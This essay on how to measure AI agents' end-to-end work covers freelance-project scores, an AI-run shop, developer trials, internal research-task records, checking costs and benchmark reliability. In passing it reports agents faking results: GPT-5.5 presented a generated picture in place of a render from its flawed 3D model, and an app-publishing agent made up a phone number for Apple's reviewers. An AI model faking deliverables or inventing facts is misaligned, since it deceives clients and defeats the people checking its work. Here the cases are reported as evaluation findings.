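An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with that of the professional who did the job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. The test is probably a little strict, because a client might well accept slightly worse work. A project that is nine-tenths finished also earns no credit.

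In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best result of 2.5%, or six freelance projects. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* attributes that result to the agent Manus and lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.1% and GPT-5 at 1.7%. At about the same time, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals in nearly half of GDPval comparisons. GDPval's tasks were shorter and mostly produced ordinary office documents, while many of the freelance projects need specialist software for 3D models, video or sound.

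The rate has since risen quickly. The latest figures are in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1% in July. The difference is trivial, since chance alone could move a rate like this by four or five points. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so the best current rate is probably higher.

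Some of the improvement came from a better setup. The three newest models worked on a full desktop with over 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $600 for a professional. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished under the limit, but someone would also have to check about six deliverables to find each acceptable one.

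The failures aren't always obvious. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model that should have produced it was crude and malformed. Fable 5 did much better work on an engagement ring, but the prongs holding the stone were still below professional standard.

The bathroom also shows why the Center still pays people to judge the results. The Center built an automatic judge and set its threshold so that it agreed with the human evaluators about earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while the human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. Catching the fake picture requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, which is the sort of computer use that the agents themselves are bad at. The judge ranked the models almost as people did (a correlation of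 0.90), so it could track progress cheaply, but it badly overstated how much work the models could do.

Projects that took the professional longer were no harder for the models. Transcribing a piece of music can be quick for a skilled person but beyond current agents, while an agent may take minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours. The Center therefore does not report a time horizon for the index.

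Freelance projects cover only the part of a profession's work that a client can describe in writing and give to a stranger. Epoch AI points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over the professions they come from.

### An AI shopkeeper

Running a business is less self-contained, because one day's mistakes carry over to the next. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the evaluation firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shopkeeper, named Claudius, lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts that it also had an identity crisis and that staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a small fraction of their value.

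For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, opened shops in New York and London, and added new tools and more agents, including one that acted as chief executive. The business stabilised and began to make money, but customers could still manipulate Claudius, and it still ran into legal problems.

Shop owners want profit, so it is a better measure than a benchmark score. But Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the organisation together, so we can't tell which change turned the loss into a profit. The customers were also unusual, since people who work at an AI company have more reason than most to test whether an AI shopkeeper can be tricked. Both phases used models that are now more than a year old. I expect current models to do better, but one that makes a profit one month could still make a costly legal mistake the next.

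### Developers with and without AI

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI saved skilled programmers time. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. From February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that the developers thought AI had made them faster.

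METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but announced in February 2026 that the data were unreliable. A growing number of developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Both problems remove the cases in which AI helps most, so the measured benefit is too small. Many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once. If a developer does two three-hour tasks at the same time, both are finished in three hours, but a trial that times each task separately will count six hours.

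In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) analysed the data anyway and found a 6% speed-up overall. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Some posts cited the update as proof of an 18% boost, which Bowley calls a misreading. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but describes its data as "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

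The 19% slowdown is therefore no longer a fair description of what AI does for programmers. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because surveys have partly replaced trials. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times in March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. This is a reason to discount the newer estimates, although it isn't a contradiction, because the survey respondents and the trial's developers were different groups. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

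### Research tasks at OpenAI

A company that studies its own records avoids the problem of recruiting people who will work without AI. OpenAI uses an AI classifier on its researchers' sessions with agents to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent succeeded.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without an intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. An intervention is a correction or decision by a person while the agent is working. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These are averages, and results vary widely by kind of work. Agents are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing inference code.

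OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rise overstates the agents' improvement if researchers have learned which tasks agents are good at, and understates it if they have started delegating harder tasks of the same length.

Earlier figures show how much human help matters. In September, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. Counting those tasks as successes would more than double the success rate compared with counting only tasks completed without intervention. OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so this claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a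 day. OpenAI's figures don't show how much work each intervention took, which could range from answering a quick question to spending an afternoon finding the agent's mistake.

Researchers evidently find the agents valuable despite their failures. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would, hypothetically, have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. A failed attempt wastes little of a researcher's time if it runs in the background and the failure is easy to recognise. In interviews, researchers still complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

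Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. An agent could lead a task and still need several interventions, so the 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

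According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has found that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. The writer Ramez Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

The benchmark half of this ratio is a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon show roughly how the two rise together, so an ECI score can stand in for a missing horizon. Using Epoch AI's figure from the index's launch, of one doubling for every five points, the conversion is

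$$h = h_0 \times 2^{(E-E_0)/5}$$

where $E$ is the model's ECI score, and $E_0$ and $h_0$ are the score and horizon of a model that METR has tested. A model 20 points above the reference gets a horizon 16 times as long. If a doubling really took four points, it would be 32 times as long, and if it took six, about 10 times. Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally*, adds that ECI and the time horizon may share the same measurement faults.

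Naam also gives a larger ratio, with the best models' converted horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. But 27 hours is the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models at *50%* success. In METR's original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. The same reduction would bring 27 hours down to about five to seven hours, or 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. So the 33-fold ratio is plausible, if on the high side, but the 133-fold ratio looks far too large for public models.

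The internal half can be checked too. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to OpenAI's success rates, with the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

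The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, but at 50% success METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. The choice of success rate also affects the trend. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing far more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks, and at 80% success it hardly grew. At 50% it doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data.

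Impossible tasks could explain much of the difference between the two success rates. Real requests sometimes rest on a false assumption or need data that nobody has, while METR tries to include only tasks that can be done. If a share $f$ of tasks is impossible and the agent has a half-life of $h$ on the rest, its success rate on tasks of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = (1-f)\,2^{-t/h}.$$

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon falls by about a quarter and the 80% horizon by almost three quarters. If 20% are impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Naam discusses this objection. Measuring how often researchers succeed at the same tasks would be a good way to settle it.

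The two measures may also define task length differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and its own comparison found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a researcher who already knows the code would take, that difference alone could account for a 12-fold gap. OpenAI's measure also excludes any task in which a researcher stepped in, even if the agent would have finished without help.

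Another objection is that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. This matters for the 133-fold ratio, which compares OpenAI's figure with the best models from any company, but much less for the 33-fold ratio, which matches the models being compared. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Correcting for errors in METR's task lengths by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considers would still leave the 33-fold ratio at about 14.

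Naam is right that a company shouldn't read METR's time horizon as the length of task it can delegate to AI. But the ratio of 33 combines differences in tasks, timing and the definition of success, so it is a poor estimate of how much METR overstates the models' ability.

### Two large rewrites

Some of the most impressive results come from projects in which an expert worked with agents throughout. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), he describes how he moved about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Claude.

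GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), one engineer did most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

Reading 535,000 lines at one line a second would take about 19 eight-hour days, longer than the whole Bun port took, so most of the checking had to be automatic. A port suits automatic checking because the old program already shows what the new one should do. When the two behave differently on the same input, one of them is usually wrong, and an agent can keep trying until they agree. Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript programs, so they can run on the Rust version as well as the Zig one.

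The freelance projects have no such automatic check. No program can test whether an advertisement for a tree-care company inspires trust, and no error message appears when an agent fakes a bathroom. This difference probably explains much of why agents could help port half a million lines of code in the same summer that the best of them failed 84% of freelance projects.

The work also depended on its supervisors, who had to decide that the rewrite was worth doing, divide it into parts, and notice when passing the tests wasn't enough. Sumner knew Bun better than almost anyone, and a newcomer with the same agents might not have recognised a bad design until it was hard to change.

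Successful rewrites are also more likely than failed ones to be written about. Anthropic bought Bun in 2025, and GitHub sells coding agents, so both had a reason to publicise their results. The estimate of a year or two for GitHub's rewrite is one engineer's opinion, and METR's trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time. But the developers in that trial were off by tens of percentage points. For GitHub's rewrite to have saved no labour, the engineer's estimate would have to be several times too high.

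## How should capability be judged, and what are benchmarks still good for?

A good test of end-to-end work gives an agent a fair sample of real assignments and records the cost of its mistakes and of the human help it receives. Existing tests do parts of this. FrontierCode applies maintainers' standards, but no maintainer reads the submissions. OpenAI's records show whether a researcher stepped in, but not how long the help took. As an example of a fuller test, suppose a law firm wants to know whether an agent can review commercial leases, a job that takes one of its lawyers four hours.

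1. The firm draws leases at random from those its clients send in. If the lawyers chose them, they would probably pick the tidy ones. Some requests will be impossible, perhaps because pages are missing, so lawyers do a share of the same assignments to show what success rate is achievable.
2. The agent gets what a new lawyer would get, including the client's email, the files and access to the firm's systems. Nobody rewrites the request or picks out the relevant documents first.
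3. The partner who normally receives the reviews decides whether each one could go to the client, without knowing whether a lawyer or the agent wrote it. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written fixes that their own projects had merged, so an agent's acceptance rate means little without a human one beside it.
4. The agent does some of the leases several times, because one success doesn't show that it would succeed again.
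5. The firm records every intervention, the time spent on checking, the agent's bill, and the harm that each failure did or would have done.

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe a related kind of test, in which researchers give an agent one long, real task and study closely how it went. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the app, release a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass its review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where some login details were stored. It also made up a phone number for the reviewers, which nobody would have learned from looking at the finished app. The experiment cost about $1,000. Only $25 went on development, and the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished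 its review.

These details come from the logs, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to publish the logs, along with the costs and every intervention. Logs of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even an evaluator with automated help may overlook something.

Kapoor's group wanted to find the most an agent can do, to give early warning of what may soon be common. It told Apple about its result four weeks before publishing, because agents may soon be able to flood app stores with submissions. For an early warning, it makes sense to help an agent past an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots). The law firm needs to know what an agent does on an ordinary day, so it should count the same help against the agent.

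### What checking costs

Say the agent's lease reviews are good enough 80% of the time, and a lawyer needs an hour to check one. If the lawyer catches every bad review and redoes the work, the expected human time per lease is

$$1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.8 \text{ hours},$$

less than half of what the job takes without the agent. But if the lawyer misses one bad review in ten, and each missed one costs the firm 200 hours, perhaps because nobody noticed a deadline for ending the lease, the expected time is

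$$1 + 0.2\,(0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 200) \approx 5.7 \text{ hours}.$$

The firm would then do better without the agent, although the agent's success rate is the same.

More generally, let $H$ be the time a person needs for the job, $R$ the time needed to check it, $w$ the agent's success rate, $m$ the share of failures that the checker misses, and $L$ the cost of a missed failure in hours. The agent saves time only if

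$$w > 1 - \frac{H-R}{(1-m)H + mL}.$$

For the four-hour lease review, this gives:

| Checking time | Bad reviews missed | Cost of each missed one | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | None | – | 25% |
| 1 hour | 10% | 20 hours | 46% |
| 1 hour | 1% | 200 hours | 50% |
| 1 hour | 10% | 200 hours | 87% |
| 3 hours | 10% | 200 hours | 96% |
| No checking | All | 200 hours | 98% |
| 1 hour | 10% | 2,000 hours | 98.5% |

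An agent worth using for one job could be a liability in another. Better checking can also substitute for a better agent. If the lawyer missed 1% of bad reviews instead of 10%, the success rate the agent needs would fall from 87% to 50%.

The calculation is unfair to the agent in one way, because it treats the lawyers' own work as flawless. If lawyers made a 200-hour mistake in about 1% of the leases they reviewed themselves, including the ones they redid after the agent, the two arrangements would be roughly equal, at about 6 hours each. So the firm has to measure its own error rate before it can decide, and it may never have done that.

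The firm also has to run a fairly large trial. In the example, one lease in 50 ends in the expensive mistake, so a trial of 20 leases has a 67% chance of containing no such case. If it contained none, the firm would measure about 1.8 hours per lease and adopt the agent. The firm needs about 150 leases for a 95% chance of including at least one such case. Even then, the checker by definition missed the mistake, so somebody else has to re-examine the reviews that passed.

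### Trials, records and staged use

If the firm adopted the agent and its lawyers got faster, the leases might just have been simpler that month. A randomised trial addresses this by randomly assigning leases to be done with or without the agent. It measures the difference AI makes, counting human mistakes in both groups. It works only while people accept the assignment, and METR's second developer trial became unreliable when developers stopped doing so.

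Deployment records, which log what happens when people use an agent in their normal work, can cover thousands of jobs, so they are the best place to look for failures that happen once in 50 or once in 5,000 cases. But people choose what to delegate, and their choices affect the success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of routine leases and 40% of unusual ones. If lawyers give it four routine leases for every unusual one, the records will show a success rate of 80%. If they come to trust it and delegate equal numbers of each, the same agent's success rate will fall to 65%.

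A staged trial limits the damage while the firm is learning. At first the agent reviews leases that lawyers are also reviewing, and the firm uses only the lawyers' versions. Next the firm uses the agent's reviews but checks them all, and later it checks only a sample. The later stages also show how people adapt. A lawyer who has approved 200 good reviews in a row may read the next one less carefully, which raises $m$, and a short trial wouldn't reveal that.

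In *Compass and certificate*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo points out that a product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot and then decide, but regulators can't easily do the same. They must often either act after the harm is done or require standard evidence before release, and companies will optimise for whatever standard the rule sets.

### Why nobody tests everything this way

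In one experiment, Anthropic's agents built a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer. A single run cost about $20,000. Testing one model on 20 projects of that size, five times each, would cost about $2 million. Among the earlier tests that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, reported costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relationship to the difficulty of the task.

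These tests are bad at ranking models because they have so few runs that two attempts by one model can differ more than attempts by two different models. They are also hard to repeat, because an agent with internet access may find last year's published solution, and a different evaluator may step in at different points.

People's time is also expensive. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars, even if every attempt succeeded. In METR's original study, about half of the human attempts failed. Models would also improve before the test was ready. If their time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will more than triple in the six months it might take to build.

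End-to-end tests also can't be run until the model exists. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run can't test how well the future model reviews a lease, and neither can a government deciding whether to prepare for that model. Both have to rely on trends in computation and in the scores of earlier models.

### When rankings hold but scores don't

Benchmarks have corrected experts' opinions of AI methods, both when they were too high and when they were too low. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 test of speech transcription in which the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. That result helped cause a long slump in funding. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for identifying what is in a photograph, and set off the deep learning boom.

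Researchers competed on the same ImageNet photographs for years, and many suspected that the newer models were simply tuned to them. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, a drop equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models ranked in nearly the same order. The original leader came third, and AlexNet, the 2012 winner, was 64th on both sets.

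The new scores followed the old ones closely:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

Each point that models gained on the old photographs therefore came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. If the later models had mostly been tuned to the old photographs, the gain on the new ones would have been smaller. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were just slightly harder. The benchmark was a good guide for choosing a model, although the best model's score of 83% overstated its ability to recognise objects by 11 points.

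In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues from such results that benchmarks drove progress because model rankings carry over to other data, even though scores don't. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because statisticians say to keep a test set locked away, while AI researchers put theirs on the internet and tuned models to them. The most striking evidence that rankings carry over is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

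Koyejo distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass and using it as a certificate. Developers use a compass to see whether a change made the model better, and a wrong reading wastes some training. A certificate has to show that a system is good enough to trust, so its score has to mean something by itself. If it is wrong, the people harmed usually had no part in the test. Koyejo warns that even a compass can mislead, for instance if developers train for the test or if models cheat.

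### Do language models still rank reliably?

Hardt thinks rankings of language models are less stable than ImageNet rankings were. Developers train language models on much of the internet, so outsiders don't know how much each model has trained on questions like those in a test. A worse model can rank higher if it has trained on more such questions.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same practice for each of 24 benchmarks by briefly training them on example questions before testing them. They measured agreement between the benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With this training, the average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If we ignore ties, this means two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. For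 pairs of mathematics benchmarks, $\tau$ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

This is good evidence that unequal practice causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and some were as old as GPT-2, so the result may not hold for the best current models. The result also describes what a model can do after extra training, so a customer who will use the model as sold should still look at ordinary scores, as Zhang and colleagues accept.

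Equal practice might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a leaderboard as a game between developers, in which an outcome is stable if no developer could gain by changing its tuning. It proves that current benchmarks have no stable outcome. If every model received the same tuning before the test, under mild conditions there would be exactly one stable outcome, and it would rank the models by their underlying quality.

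Combining many benchmarks into one ranking creates a different problem, which Hardt compares to counting votes. If model A beats model B on two benchmarks and loses on a third, A has the better average place. Suppose two weak models are then added that come last on the first two benchmarks but place between B and A on the third. A's places become first, first and fourth, while B's remain second, second and first, so B now leads even though neither model has changed. This affects leaderboards that average places, and is a good reason to look at the separate results before choosing between two close rivals.

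A fair ranking also needs the same test conditions for every model. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the scaffold has a huge effect on agent benchmark scores, especially for weaker models. The most common source of serious error is the service through which testers access the model, and these errors particularly affect new models. A ranking compiled from different companies' announcements is therefore less trustworthy than one from a single tester.

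### Questions that suit a benchmark

Benchmarks can help show why an agent succeeded or failed because they let researchers change one thing at a time, whereas in a real job many things vary at once. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes several such uses.

Epoch AI tested whether models get better with practice, as a new employee does, by having them play a long, strategic board game repeatedly. The models played reasonably well from the start but improved little, if at all. If a future model did improve with practice, safety tests before release would be a weaker guide to what it might later learn to do.

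Benchmarks can also test whether a model's skill extends beyond what its developer trained it on. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and that developers are unlikely to have used in training. On MirrorCode, where models must rebuild large programs from scratch, they do nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones. Both results are evidence against the view that models only repeat what they have practised, though Epoch AI is less sure whether this holds for work that is hard to check.

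Benchmarks can also reveal an ability before it causes trouble. Epoch AI thinks cybersecurity benchmarks arguably did this before AI hacking turned up in a real incident.

Benchmarks can also help explain failures. At a staff meeting, Epoch AI laid out the labelled parts of some IKEA furniture and gave models the manual. The models had to find the step in which each part first appears, and in the spring of 2026 the best ones were right about 40% of the time. When an agent gives a technician bad repair instructions, a test like this helps show whether it planned badly or just misread the diagram.

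Classic benchmarks, which use short written questions that experts can answer and a computer can mark, no longer challenge the best models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends giving up at least one of those features, although this takes more time and money. Using existing judges can save some of the money. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same rules as human ones. Epoch AI suggests that AI could likewise try to publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. If the organisers agreed, such a test would have much of the realism of end-to-end assessment, with an experienced recipient to judge the result.

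In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, staff members disagree about how useful benchmarks still are. One suggests that benchmarks now cover less of what people want to know. Another almost calls this "a golden age of benchmarking", because more capable models give benchmarks more to measure. Both could be right if benchmarks can answer more questions than before but the number of interesting questions is growing even faster.

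### The forecasting record

Over the past two years, most people expected too little of AI, even though the faults of benchmarks might suggest that people who took the scores seriously would have expected too much. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
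|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
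| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

On both benchmarks, Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI researchers did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

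Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and several measure much the same thing, so this isn't a neutral sample. Developers train for benchmarks, which could explain the high scores, but forecasters also underestimated customers' payments and the solution of a Millennium Prize problem, which aren't benchmark scores.

Todd gives three reasons for his forecasting mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. And he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas, so he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like Navier–Stokes by the end of 2027. This gap is a standard objection to benchmarks, but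 here he would have done better to give it less weight.

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and it has had little. So the people who underestimated what AI could do were about right on how soon it would change the economy. A forecaster who had predicted mass unemployment directly from test scores would have been badly wrong.

Ajeya Cotra's 2026 forecasts are a warning against overcorrecting. In January she forecast a 24-hour horizon, but in March she abandoned that forecast and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. Claude Opus 4.6 had just solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that were thought to take a person more than eight hours, though it solved only four of them reliably. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, but it covers only public models and a changed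 set of tasks, so her second guess could still prove more accurate.

Cotra expected more partly because of the trend, and partly because a project that takes months can usually be divided among several people, while a one-hour job is hard to share. If agents could dependably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage others and keep making progress on software projects of any size. She doubts that this would work fully, because splitting up a six-month project well enough for workers who never see the whole could itself take two months.
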